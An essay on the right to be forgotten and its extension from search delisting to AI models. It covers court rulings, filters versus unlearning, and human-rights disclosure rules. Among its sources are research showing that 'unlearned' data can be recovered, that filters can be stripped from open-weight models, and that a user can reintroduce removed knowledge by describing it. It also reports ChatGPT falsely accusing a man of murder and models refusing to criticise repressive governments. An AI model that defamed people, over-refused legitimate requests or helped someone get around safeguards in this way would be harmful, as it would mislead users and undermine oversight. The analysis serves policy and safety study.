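In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices about a forced sale of property to recover social security debts. The notices named Mario Costeja González, who owned one of the properties. Years later, after the paper had put the edition online, the notices appeared in Google searches for his name. Spain's data protection authority refused to make the newspaper delete them, because a ministry had ordered their publication, but it told Google to remove the links. Google challenged the order in court, and the Spanish judges asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), how to interpret EU law.

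The court sided with Costeja in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (CJEU, 2014). It reasoned that a name search gives any user an organised overview of a person's life, drawn from pages the user could hardly have connected otherwise. Google therefore affected Costeja's privacy separately from the newspaper and needed its own justification. A search engine may have to remove a link even if the page is lawful, true and still online. Accurate information can become "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant" over time, and the person doesn't have to show harm.

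The court also said that, as a rule, the person's rights override both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the information under that person's name. The public's interest can prevail if there is a strong reason for people to know, for example because the person is a politician. The court saw no such reason for people to find 16-year-old auction notices under Costeja's name.

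### Grounds and exceptions

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to erasure on any of six grounds. These include that the company no longer needs the data, that it processed the data unlawfully, and that the person has withdrawn consent. Another ground is that the person objects because of their particular situation, in which case the company must erase the data unless it can show compelling reasons to keep it.

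Article 17 also has five exceptions. One protects freedom of expression and information. Another protects public-interest archiving and historical or scientific research if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it. The others cover legal duties and public tasks, public health, and legal claims.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives examples in its guide for search engines, *Search engine delisting* (2026). A search engine should remove a link to a company directory that lists someone who left ten years ago. It should usually remove a link to an embarrassing forum post that an adult wrote at 14. It may refuse a senior official's request to remove a link to an article about a recent corruption scandal in his office.

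### One request from start to finish

In 1995 French investigators questioned a politician, whom the court papers call BH, about the funding of the Parti républicain. The case against him ended in February 2010 without a trial. Searches for his name still brought up articles from the start of the investigation, and most did not mention how it had ended.

BH applied to Google. According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, its staff review each request by hand and email the person a decision, with a brief explanation if they refuse. Google refused BH's request, and he complained to the French privacy regulator, CNIL, which closed his complaint in March 2016. He then challenged CNIL before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which combined his case with three others and sent questions to the CJEU.

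The other applicants were a former local politician who wanted to hide a satirical photomontage about her alleged affair with a mayor, a former spokesman for the Church of Scientology, and a man sentenced to seven years in prison for sexually assaulting children. The CJEU answered in September 2019, in *GC and Others v CNIL*, three and a half years after CNIL closed BH's complaint. The French judges still had to apply the answer.

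All four cases involved sensitive information. With some exceptions, EU law prohibits companies from processing data about people's political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sex life, and it tightly restricts data about crimes. A search engine could hardly operate if it had to check every page for such data in advance, so the court held that these rules apply to it only once someone asks it to remove a link. The company must then assess whether showing the link in results for that person's name is "strictly necessary" for the public's freedom of information, according to the court's press summary, *The prohibition on processing certain categories of sensitive personal data* (CJEU, 2019).

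For criminal cases, the company must consider factors such as how serious the offence was, how the proceedings ended, how much time has passed, and the person's role in public life and behaviour. Even if it may keep the links, it must arrange the results to reflect the current legal position. If BH lost, Google would still have to put a page about the 2010 decision above the articles from 1995.

The newspapers that published those articles may never hear about the dispute. The EDPB advises search engines that they generally do not need to tell a site that they have removed a link to it. Google used to notify sites, but the Swedish Data Protection Authority found that it had no legal basis for doing so and that the prospect of notification could deter people from applying. Google lost its last chance to appeal in December 2023. It has since stopped telling publishers which pages a removal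 affects, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* (2024). A journalist who could explain why an old article still matters therefore has no opportunity to do so.

### Worldwide removal and disputed facts

On the day it decided BH's case, the CJEU also ruled on whether links must be removed worldwide. CNIL had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove links from its search engine worldwide. In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l’informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (CJEU, 2019), the court held that Google had to remove them only from the versions of its search engine for EU member states, but also had to prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from finding them through other versions. EU law lets the member states' regulators jointly weigh privacy against the public's interest in information, but it has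 no such procedure for the rest of the world. The ruling still allows a national regulator or court to order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved.

In a later case, two managers of an investment group asked Google to remove links to articles that criticised the group's business model and, they said, contained false information. Google replied that it did not know whether the articles were accurate. In 2022 the court held that applicants must show that the information, or a significant part of it, is obviously inaccurate. According to the court's summary, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (CJEU, 2022), they need only provide evidence that they could reasonably be expected to find, and do not have to sue the publisher first.

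Google does not have to investigate the facts itself. If the evidence leaves room for doubt, Google can refuse to remove the link and leave the matter to a regulator or court, but it must warn users about such proceedings once it knows of them. If the applicant proves that a significant part of the linked content is false, the public's right to information no longer counts in favour of keeping the link.

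### How often Google agrees

Between May 2014 and 16 February 2025, Google received 1,728,375 requests to remove a total of 6,809,234 links. It removed 51.3% of the roughly 5.9 million links it had decided on. The share of people who got what they wanted may be different, because one request can cover many links. Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026) reports that Poles made nearly 24,200 requests in 2025, up from roughly 13,800 the year before, and that Google approves about half.

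Private individuals have made about 91% of removal requests since 2016, and politicians and officials less than 2%. Many of the removed links lead to directories rather than journalism. Mrkoll.se, a Swedish service for looking people up, has lost the most links. None of the ten most affected sites is a newspaper, although those ten account for only about a tenth of removals.

Professionals also use the system heavily. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, a study of Google's data, found that 1,000 requesters, or 0.2% of the total, accounted for 16% of all the links submitted for removal. Many of these requesters were law firms and reputation management companies.

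### The case for copying it

Under this system, a named person has to make each request, and it has to concern information about that person. A ministry that wanted people to forget a massacre could not apply. The remedy is also narrow, because a successful request removes a link only from searches for the applicant's name and leaves the page itself in place. If Google makes a mistake, it hides one page from people who search for one name, whereas a badly drafted statute could affect all of a model's answers about a subject.

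The test also lets courts treat similar people differently. In 2018 the High Court in London decided the claims of two businessmen with old convictions. The judge, Mark Warby, ordered Google to remove links about the one who had admitted his guilt and shown remorse, and whose offence had little bearing on his current work. He ruled against the other, who had received a much longer sentence, was still in business and showed no remorse. A rule that people may hide convictions after a set number of years would not have reflected these differences. Warby also gave reasons that later applicants could read.

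Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, an adviser to the CJEU, warned in 2013 that if search engines had to settle such conflicts case by case, they would either remove every link that anyone complained about or be overwhelmed by requests. Google's figures are some evidence against both predictions, since the company has refused to remove nearly half the links it has reviewed and has kept up with most of the requests.

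### Decisions out of view

Courts wrote the test, but Google, a private company, applies it in nearly every case. Fortune (2018) reported that applicants seldom appealed against Google's decisions and that very few cases reached a court. The two businessmen's case, the first of its kind in Britain, came almost four years after *Google Spain*. The public can read the judgments in a few unusual disputes. For the other decisions, it can read the reasons only in some anonymous examples that Google has chosen to publish.

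The right to appeal is also one-sided. An applicant whose request is refused can complain to a regulator, but if it is granted, readers who can no longer find the page under his name don't know that anything is missing, and the publisher may not know either. Google is supposed to consider the interests of readers and publishers, but it risks legal trouble mainly when it refuses a request. Its high refusal rate suggests that it doesn't grant requests just to avoid that risk, though a smaller company with fewer lawyers might.

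An AI developer would probably have an even stronger incentive than Google to agree to removal requests. Google's search engine would become visibly worse if it dropped too many links, but a chatbot that stopped mentioning a private person's bankruptcy would work as well as before for almost everyone.

### From links to weights

The reasoning in *Google Spain* applies well to chatbots. The court worried that search engines make it easy to assemble a profile of someone from scattered pages. A chatbot can write the profile itself, and the user may not be able to tell which parts came from a newspaper, which came from an old forum post and which the chatbot made up. If a list of links interferes with someone's privacy, a paragraph of unqualified claims about their life probably does too.

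The remedy used for search results is harder to match in an AI model. The closest equivalent is a filter that stops the model from connecting a name with a fact. Changing the model's weights goes much further.

| | De-indexing | Filter on a model's answers | Change to a model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user no longer gets | One link, in searches for one name | Answers that connect the name with the fact | The fact, however the user asks for it, if the change works |
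| Where it applies | Usually the EU | Any country the operator chooses | Everywhere that people use those weights |
| What the user can still find | The page, through other search terms | The fact without the name, if the filter is precise | Nothing from the model's own memory |
| How the company undoes it | It restores the link | It switches off the filter | It goes back to earlier weights or trains the model again |

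If BH had won, a historian studying the Parti républicain's finances could still search for the party's name and read about him in the 1995 articles. If a developer had instead removed BH's part in the investigation from a model's weights, the model would give the historian an incomplete account of the investigation, without a link to the articles.

Changing a model's weights would also affect users outside the EU, and EU law has no procedure for considering their interests. The developer of a closed model could keep a separate set of weights for Europe, but that would be expensive. Separate weights would be pointless for an open-weight model, because Europeans could download the original version.

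The number of requests would also be a problem. Google received about 177,000 in 2024, or more than 480 a day. Removing a link takes little effort and does not affect other links, but a long series of edits can ruin a model. A developer that received even a fraction of Google's requests would therefore have to use filters or hold the requests until it next trained a model.

One of the CJEU's remedies might work better in models than removal. In BH's case, the court said a search engine that was allowed to keep the old links still had to show the outcome of the criminal case first. A developer could similarly make its model mention that the case ended without a trial whenever it mentions the investigation. This would correct the misleading impression BH complained about without depriving users of information. It wouldn't help someone who was convicted and wants people to stop hearing about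 it.

### Whether a model contains personal data

The right to erasure applies only to personal data, so a developer might argue that a model's weights are just numbers and contain nothing to erase. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, although people could still have rights over a chatbot's output about them.

The EDPB disagreed that December. In its Opinion 28/2024, it told regulators not to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if extraction attempts and ordinary questions each have an insignificant chance of revealing data about the people in its training set. Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain that data. A model that can recite a private person's address would therefore probably fail,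 while one that has learned only general patterns might pass.

If a developer has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can choose a proportionate response under the EDPB's opinion. They can fine the developer, temporarily restrict use of the model, or order the deletion of some or all of the training data or of the whole model. The EDPB also suggests that developers let people report a model that repeats their personal data, so they can consider unlearning. The opinion does not settle what a developer must do to erase one person's data from a finished model. The EDPB advises regulators, and courts can disagree with it.

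### False statements about people

noyb, a privacy group in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, has tested how this law applies to chatbots. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had told him that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts that contained his name, but that would also have blocked everything else ChatGPT could tell people about him. The Austrian regulator passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart in September 2024, and the Irish regulator was still working on it the following March.

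By then noyb had filed a second complaint, in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had never been accused of a crime, had asked ChatGPT about himself, and the answer he got was that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The answer also contained true details, including the number and sex of his children and his home town. ChatGPT stopped repeating the claim after it gained the ability to search the web, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. The group asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model.

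On the merits, Holmen has a much easier case than the investment managers who sued Google. He can show that the story is false, and no publisher's freedom of expression is at stake because no newspaper published it. But it is difficult to say what OpenAI should erase, because the model probably never stored a statement that Holmen was a murderer. It generated the story when he asked, and it could generate a different one next time. An order to delete a record therefore fits poorly, but an order to stop making unsupported criminal accusations against private people would at least address the problem.

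### Whether suppression could be enough

Floridi (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, places these disputes in what he calls a "delete culture". For most of history, people had to work to preserve information. Digital information accumulates by itself, so the hard decision now is what to delete. Floridi uses the term for information that is legal in itself but that people want removed for other reasons, usually privacy or intellectual property. He distinguishes removing such information from censorship.

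Floridi, who sat on the council that advised Google after the Costeja ruling, points out that the court did not order anything deleted. Google blocked access to the notices in searches for one name and in one region, and anyone determined to find them still could. He thinks researchers who cite the right to be forgotten as a reason to develop unlearning often overlook this.

Floridi imagines someone asking ChatGPT about Costeja's finances. The chatbot could reply that a court ruling prevents it from answering, but a cleverly worded prompt might still extract the information. Floridi would prefer a model that does not contain the information, and he expects people to claim a "right to be unlearnt".

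Floridi also sees dangers in unlearning. Autocrats could use it for censorship and propaganda. Developers might collect whatever data they liked if they knew they could remove it later. Or companies might rarely use it, because blocking is cheaper and easier to reverse. He insists that the law should not demand the impossible, so his proposed right depends on whether unlearning works.

So far, unlearning often fails to remove personal data from a model. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) made models memorise invented personal data and then unlearn some of it. They recovered up to 97% of the postcodes that one model had supposedly forgotten. A model trained without those postcodes did not reveal them.

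*Forget Me Not?* (2026), a law review article from Columbia University by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, compares such methods with the requirements of privacy law. Legislators wrote these laws for databases, where a company can simply delete a record. Hutson and colleagues conclude that approximate unlearning and filters often fail to meet the GDPR's right to erasure. Even a model that behaves as if it had never seen someone's data may retain patterns that help others identify that person. They recommend unlearning as a partial remedy alongside other measures, such as collecting less personal data. They also recommend that developers use the more thorough methods for legally significant requests and filters for everyday safety.

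Whether suppression is enough probably depends on the person's complaint. If he objects to what a chatbot tells strangers about him, a reliable filter gives him roughly what Costeja got, and in some ways more, because anyone could still find the auction notices about Costeja with different search terms. It would be odd for a court to demand much more of an AI developer than of Google merely because both cases involve a "right to be forgotten".

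A filter does not satisfy a person who wants the developer to stop holding his data, because the data is still in the weights. Under the EDPB's test, regulators would ask how easily someone could extract it. With an open-weight model, anyone can remove the filter and run a recovery method like the one Hu and colleagues used, so suppression should not count as erasure. With a closed model, outsiders would find this harder, but the developer could still extract the data, and the test also covers the developer's means. A regulator might reasonably accept a filter for now if the developer also leaves the data out of its next model. The person would then have to trust the developer to do so, or the regulator would have to check.

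### Four requests, one claimant

Only one of the four test requests comes from a person who wants information about himself removed. The law on search results provides little guidance on the other three, which have no individual claimant.

The pathogen protocol is not personal data, so nobody could use Article 17 to have it removed. A legislature could adopt a similar procedure and let a public health agency apply to a court, which would hear evidence and give reasons. But somebody would have to argue against removal. In search cases Google does this, and it has an interest in keeping its results complete. A developer has little to gain from defending its model's knowledge of a dangerous protocol, so vaccine researchers would need a right to take part in the case.

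A government cannot claim a right to privacy over the killings of 1989, and the GDPR does not protect the dead. A living officer or official could still ask a developer to stop connecting his name with the killings. Google's published examples include a similar request from Belgium, where someone who had been involved in important historical events in South America asked it to remove two news articles and two archived documents, saying that they endangered the requester's family. Google refused because of the historical nature of the events. A court would probably also refuse an officer who gave orders in Beijing, but it is less certain to refuse a conscript. A filter on the conscript's name would leave the model's account of the killings intact. If a developer instead edited the weights for hundreds of such people, it might damage that account, even though nobody had asked for that.

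A religion has no privacy rights either, and neither do its dead founders. Believers offended by a joke would have no claim under this law. A living preacher might have one if the joke were about him, much as the French politician had over the photomontage, though the GDPR also requires member states to protect artistic expression. If a developer removed religious satire on its own initiative, satirists could not go to a privacy regulator to have it restored, because the law provides for requests to remove information but not to restore it.

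The man with the old conviction does better under this view than under the previous three. He could apply to the developer, and if it refused, a regulator or judge would consider the offence, the time since and his present role. He would have a good chance if the offence was minor and decades old and he had lived a private life since, but a poor one if it was like that of a Belgian applicant sentenced to seven years for rape and sexual abuse. Google refused to remove most of the links in that applicant's request.

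If he won, the developer would most likely add a filter. It would have to block answers about him without also blocking answers about everyone who shares his name, as a filter on the name David Mayer did. He would also have to apply to every other developer whose model could describe the conviction, and he could not have the information removed from downloaded copies of open-weight models.

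## The view that whoever decides must meet human rights standards and disclose the decision

Developers, legislatures, regulators and judges can all remove knowledge for good or bad reasons, so supporters of this view care less about who decides than about how. They think anyone who removes knowledge from a widely used model should have to justify the removal under international human rights law and tell the public about it. A ban on hidden alteration would demand less, because it would let a company openly remove knowledge of a massacre from its model, which would fail the human rights test.

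### The three-part test

The test comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that more than 170 countries have joined. The article protects the right to seek and receive information as well as the right to speak, so it covers someone who asks a chatbot about history. *General comment No. 34* (2011), by the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the treaty, explains when a state may restrict these rights.

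The restriction must be based on a law that is public and precise and doesn't give officials unlimited discretion. It must also serve one of the aims listed in the article, which are to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. It must be necessary and proportionate, which means that it works, that no less intrusive measure would work, and that its harm to expression is in proportion to the interest it protects. The state has to prove all this, including "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat".

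Because the covenant binds states rather than companies, supporters rely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights for companies, though no court enforces them. Under these principles, a company that faces conflicting demands should still look for ways to honour human rights. It is also responsible for harm linked to its business relationships, which could include harm to a bank's customers when the bank builds on the company's model. The Oversight Board already judges Meta's content decisions by these standards. When a company makes its own decisions, a clear published policy takes the place of a statute.

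The UN Human Rights Committee asks states to protect people from private acts that impair free expression, and to prevent private media groups from becoming too dominant. A developer might object that removing knowledge from a model violates nobody's rights, just as a newspaper violates nobody's rights by leaving out a story. The Committee's position is a better answer to a company whose model underlies hundreds of products than to a small developer with many competitors.

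### A pathogen protocol and a massacre

Suppose a legislature orders developers to remove laboratory methods for making certain pathogens more transmissible. A statute that names the pathogens and the kinds of method would probably be precise enough, but an order to remove "dangerous biology" would not. Public health and national security are both permitted aims.

Necessity is harder to establish, because the state would have to show that the model gives an attacker real help beyond what a library offers. The committee also warns that secrecy laws should not generally cover scientific progress, so ordinary virology would have to stay in the model.

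The result may also depend on how the developer removes the protocol. In a closed model, a filter might protect the public just as well and do less damage to other knowledge, in which case changing the weights would not be the least intrusive measure. Anyone can remove a filter from an open-weight model, so the state has a better case for requiring changes to the weights. But if a little fine-tuning brings the protocol back, the removal still fails the test because it burdens researchers without stopping attackers.

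An order to remove knowledge of the 1989 killings fails every part of the test. Developers can't tell from a ban on "harming the national image" which history they may keep, and the public can't read keyword lists that companies compile in private. The Chinese government could claim that it was protecting public order or national security, but the committee does not let states use security laws to withhold information of legitimate public interest that does not harm national security. Knowing how civilians died in 1989 also has no direct and immediate connection to a threat to anyone today. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so others can judge the order by this test, although it does not legally bind the Chinese government.

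Other historical cases are less clear. The committee's comment rejects general bans on incorrect interpretations of past events, which seems to rule out laws against Holocaust denial. Yet in 1996 the same committee accepted France's conviction of Robert Faurisson, an academic who denied that the Nazis had used gas chambers, so lawyers could disagree about how the test applies to Grok's post about Auschwitz.

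### What the Oversight Board recommends

In July 2026, the Oversight Board recommended several kinds of disclosure after finding that leading models refused requests to criticise repressive governments more often than requests to criticise free ones.

On this view, companies should publish government requests that affect a model's output and explain how they responded. The disclosures should cover training, fine-tuning, review before release, and public use. Disclosure matters in the early stages because a government that reviews an unreleased model could have knowledge removed before any user encountered it, whereas a request to remove an online post concerns something people have already seen.

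Companies should also publish a policy on government demands that conflict with human rights law. Social media companies have had such policies for years, and sometimes obey a country's law by blocking a post only there. An AI developer could promise to comply with one country's speech law only by using a local filter, without changing the model's weights.

Users should get a notice when a law, a company policy, a formal request or informal pressure affects an answer. The notice should identify the restriction and the country it comes from. Meta has shown that this is feasible for social media by telling users when it removed their content because of a government request. AI filters could do the same, because the software that blocks an answer can also display a message. If a subject has been removed from a model's weights, there is no blocked answer to set off a message. The developer would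 need separate software to recognise questions about the missing subject, or would have to post a general notice that many users would never read.

The Board recommends giving business customers standard documentation, such as a system card, that describes the developer's approach to safety. If the card listed the subjects removed from the model, a bank would at least know what its customer service tool lacked.

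Free-speech scholar Clay Calvert notes in *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026) that the FTC's proposal relied almost entirely on hypothetical examples, while the Board tested real models. But Suzor, a Board member, thinks carelessness rather than deliberate censorship could explain many of the effects (*An Export We Don't Want*). Publishing government requests would not reveal gaps that nobody had asked for, so the Board also wants companies to look for restrictions their models have picked up unintentionally.

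The Board has no authority over Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Meta funds it through a trust that Meta does not control, and one of the models the Board tested was Meta's. The Board says Meta had no role in the research.

### Lessons from search and social media

Google has published figures on government removal requests for more than a decade. *Government requests to remove content* gives six-month totals, the reasons for the requests and the share of items removed. Its categories would suit AI models well. Google's *What is a content removal request?* lists "Government criticism" and "Religious offense" among the reasons, and police forces, armed forces and officials acting on their own behalf among the requesters.

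Google also reports receiving forged court orders from several countries, so an AI developer would need to check that a request was genuine before altering a model. Some real court orders, Google says, forbid the recipient to discuss them or even reveal that they exist. In those cases a developer might be able to publish only the total number of orders, or nothing.

Totals show how often governments ask, but nobody can judge a particular decision from them. Lumen, a research project at Harvard, collects copies of the requests themselves and has about 35 million, according to Harvard Law School. Lumen removes phone numbers and similar personal details but usually keeps the web addresses in copyright notices because, as Lumen's *Researchers* explains, without them nobody could see whether someone was misusing the law to censor a page. The AI equivalent of a web address would be an exact description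 of the removed subject.

However, companies contribute to Lumen voluntarily, and its *About Us* page says that the project cannot confirm that a notice is authentic and does not always know whether the company complied.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that remove or restrict a user's content to send that user a statement of reasons, which sets out the restriction, the grounds for it and the relevant facts. Platforms also send these statements to a public database, after taking out personal data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database does not contain the removed content. People can search for a statement for six months and download it for 18, after which the Commission archives it. Records about models should stay public for longer, because people may still be using the weights years later.

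The Act would not cover removing information about the 1989 killings from a model. Its duty to provide a statement applies only to information "provided by the recipient of the service", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A developer that changes its own model has not restricted any user's post, so it doesn't owe anyone a statement.

### What AI laws require

The main transparency laws for AI models cover parts of the process but do not require developers to tell the public which subjects they have deliberately removed.

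The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation that covers how they cleaned and filtered their training data, and give it to regulators on request. They must also inform companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. Some open-weight models are exempt from both duties. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, and the official template calls for a general description of how they removed illegal content. A regulator could use these rules to find out that a developer had filtered out accounts of a massacre, but the developer could probably leave this out of its public summary.

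The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish any general restrictions on how people may use a model, but removing knowledge from a model is not a restriction on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A developer that filtered out weapons data to reduce such a risk would probably mention it. The law excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, so a developer might not have to mention removing a published protocol.

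New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), sets almost the same duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states also require developers to report unauthorised changes to a model's weights, but only if the change leads to death or injury. A developer would not have to report that an employee had secretly deleted a model's knowledge of the killings of 1989. New York could eventually go further, because the law gives a new state office the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

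These two laws therefore reveal more about the removal of weapons knowledge, which is easier to defend, than about the removal of political history.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering both. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it requires developers to describe any "cleaning, processing, or other modification of datasets" and the purpose of each change. A developer that filtered out accounts of the killings would have to disclose that it had changed the data and why. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so a company might write that it had removed "sensitive material". The law also concerns datasets, so it would not clearly apply to a developer that edited the weights after training.

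xAI sued to block even this modest duty, arguing that the law exposes trade secrets and compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, but Loring (2026) stresses that the judge did not decide whether it was constitutional. xAI appealed, and a ruling was expected later in the year, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. If xAI wins, a law requiring developers to disclose each removal would also be vulnerable to legal challenge.

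### An illustrative removal record

A more specific duty could require developers to publish a short record of each deliberate removal. The table shows two invented examples, in a format that none of these laws prescribes.

| Item | Invented entry: biology | Invented entry: history |
|---|---|---|
| Target category | Biological weapons: methods for making pathogens more transmissible | Political history: killings of civilians in Beijing in 1989 |
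| Requester | National health agency | Foreign internet regulator, by telephone |
| Legal basis | A published biosecurity statute | None given |
| Method | Data filtering | Unlearning |
| Date and reach | 3 March, all users | 9 May, all users |
| Correct answers on the target | 58% before, 27% after | 90% before, 31% after |
| Correct answers on related subjects | General virology: 76% before, 74% after | Other Chinese history: 82% before, 71% after |
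| Route of appeal | Independent panel, open to researchers | None |

For data filtering, the "before" figure has to come from a comparison model trained on the unfiltered data, like the one Moonshot used. The scores on related subjects show how much other knowledge the removal damaged, which helps in judging whether it was proportionate. In the second entry, the requester and the missing legal basis would alert journalists even if they couldn't interpret the scores.

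A company that had done something embarrassing might lie about it. Outsiders would then need ways to check the record, but a regulator could at least compare the false statement with the company's files.

Developers also discard huge amounts of spam, duplicates and badly written text before training, and they couldn't publish a record for every filter. A workable rule would cover only decisions to remove a subject. Some companies would try to pass off a political removal as quality control, so whether the rule applies would also have to depend on what a filter mostly removes.

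### Whether a public list would help attackers

A list of removed hazards could show attackers what to look for. If a developer published the exact methods it had removed from a model, it would give them an expert's selection of the most dangerous ones. The texts in the forget set and the questions used to test the removal would be even more useful to them. Attackers could also compare several developers' records to find a model that still had the knowledge.

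The usual reply is tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the category and the test scores, while regulators and approved researchers see the details. Naming a broad category reveals little, since people already know that biological weapons are dangerous. Moonshot, for example, told the public that it had removed hacking material but did not publish any attacks.

California's SB 53 offers a model for disclosing a decision while withholding sensitive details. Developers may leave out details to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets, but they must generally describe what kind of information they left out and why, and keep the full version for five years. Lumen's database offers another model. A member of the public can normally open one full notice a day, while approved researchers get wider access.

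Tiers give power to whoever controls access. The Hacking But Legal blog post *Lumen's Quiet Veto on DMCA Abuse Investigations* argues that limiting access to Lumen's records has "real consequences for accountability". The danger is greater for AI models, because a government could label the removal of knowledge about a protest movement a matter of national security and move the details into the secret tier. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges a similar conflict between giving broad access to AI systems and keeping them secure.

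A sensible rule would always make public the category of knowledge removed, who requested the removal and the legal basis for it. Only technical details that could help someone cause mass harm would be secret, and an independent reviewer would check that those details fit the published category. A developer that removed knowledge of the killings of 1989 would have no grounds for secrecy under this rule, because a precise description of that removal endangers nobody.

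### The four requests under this view

Of the four requests, only the one about the pathogen protocol could justify removing knowledge from the weights, and only if the removal works and restricting access would not be enough. The public would learn that the developer had removed methods for enhancing pathogens, and vaccine researchers could see from the test scores what they had lost.

A developer asked to remove knowledge of the killings of 1989 should refuse and publish the request. If it operates in China, where it might lose its licence for refusing, the Guiding Principles would favour complying as narrowly as possible, for example with a filter for users in China and a visible notice. If the authorities forbade the notice, the company would have to leave the market or admit that it was not meeting the standard, and nobody could force it to leave.

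This view gives religious satire more protection than the others do. The UN Human Rights Committee considers blasphemy laws incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, except where they address incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. States may not use such laws to punish criticism of religious leaders or doctrine, and a restriction meant to protect morals can't be based on a single tradition. A government order to remove the satire would therefore violate these standards. It is less clear whether a developer could remove it to avoid offending customers, because the company could say it was making an editorial choice. The company would still have to disclose the removal. A school that wanted a chatbot without religious jokes could add its own filter.

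The request from the man with the old conviction serves a legitimate aim, because the covenant protects privacy and allows restrictions that protect other people's rights. Filtering answers that connect his name with the offence would be more proportionate than changing the model's weights. Somebody would still have to weigh his privacy against the public's interest, as courts do with search results. Publishing his request would defeat its purpose, so the developer should count it in a published total, such as the number of old convictions hidden that year, and disclose his name only to the regulator.

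## The view that knowledge should stay in the model and access be restricted

Under all five views so far, somebody may remove knowledge from a widely used model. A sixth view is that nobody should, at least from a general-purpose model. Developers would instead leave the knowledge in the weights and control who can get it out. A virologist and an anonymous stranger could then ask the same model the same question and get different answers.

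Most of the researchers whose work supports this view don't fully endorse it. Bogen and colleagues, for example, regard unlearning as one tool among many and accept that a developer may be able to leave out some plainly dangerous data, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But most of their doubts about removal are also reasons to try controlling access.

### What removal leaves uncontrolled

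Removal and suppression are different goals, and Bogen and colleagues argue that achieving one does not achieve the other. A model may also be able to work out deleted weapons knowledge from an ordinary school subject. High-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, so a developer who wanted to rule those out might have to remove the chemistry as well.

Neither removal nor suppression controls what people do with a model's answers. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks a model to explain the parts he doesn't understand, or to supply the details of one reaction. The same answers would be harmless in a chemistry class. Changing the weights affects this user and a chemistry student in the same way, whereas a rule about access might make it possible to treat them differently.

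Removed knowledge can also come back through the text a user supplies. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model has learned that a tiger is a big, striped cat and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer then removes the tiger perfectly. A user can still describe a big, striped cat and ask questions about it, because the model needs "big" and "striped" for zebras. If M is the original model, M′ the altered one and x a question about tigers, then:

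M′(description + x) ≈ M(x)

Their more serious example is a model that knows chemistry but has never encountered the word "bomb". A user could describe a bomb without using the word, and the model could reason from that description. Even retraining from scratch would not prevent this.

Shumailov and colleagues offer examples rather than measurements, and their argument is stronger for some knowledge than for others. Anyone can describe a tiger in three words, but a novice can't describe an unfamiliar laboratory protocol in any detail, so removing the protocol from the model might still hinder him.

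They conclude that developers need to filter questions and answers no matter what knowledge they remove from the model. But Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter has to recognise what it blocks, so a company that deletes a subject from its model and then uses a filter to guard against its return may still have the knowledge elsewhere in its system.

### What defenders would lose

Many people need dangerous knowledge for their work. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cybersecurity professionals, who need detailed information about the same vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Similarly, a doctor treating a poisoned patient needs the same knowledge of how the poison works as a poisoner does.

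Removal can also make the model less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that it can create "blind spots". For example, a model that no longer understands a type of security flaw could fail to recognise or avoid it in new situations. They argue that when the danger depends on who is asking and why, developers need ways to control access. They consider unlearning more promising for privacy, where a developer can at least identify the specific data to remove.

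### A marker that the operator controls

Token Inoculation is an attempt to build an access control into the model. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), Lee, Han and Yun of the South Korean company NAVER train a model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker, which only the service's operator can insert.

They took finished models and trained them further on 5,000 documents from the WMDP biology forget set, mixed with 10,000 general documents. Software scored each sentence in the biology documents by how much closer its wording was to a list of keywords about manipulation than to a list about clinical matters. It then put the marker in front of the roughly 40% of sentences that scored above a threshold.

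The next stage trained the model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material. The model learned to answer them when the marker came directly before the answer, and to refuse 500 of them when there was no marker. About 7,000 ordinary examples helped it keep its other abilities. In deployment, the operator leaves the marker out, so the model refuses hazardous questions by default.

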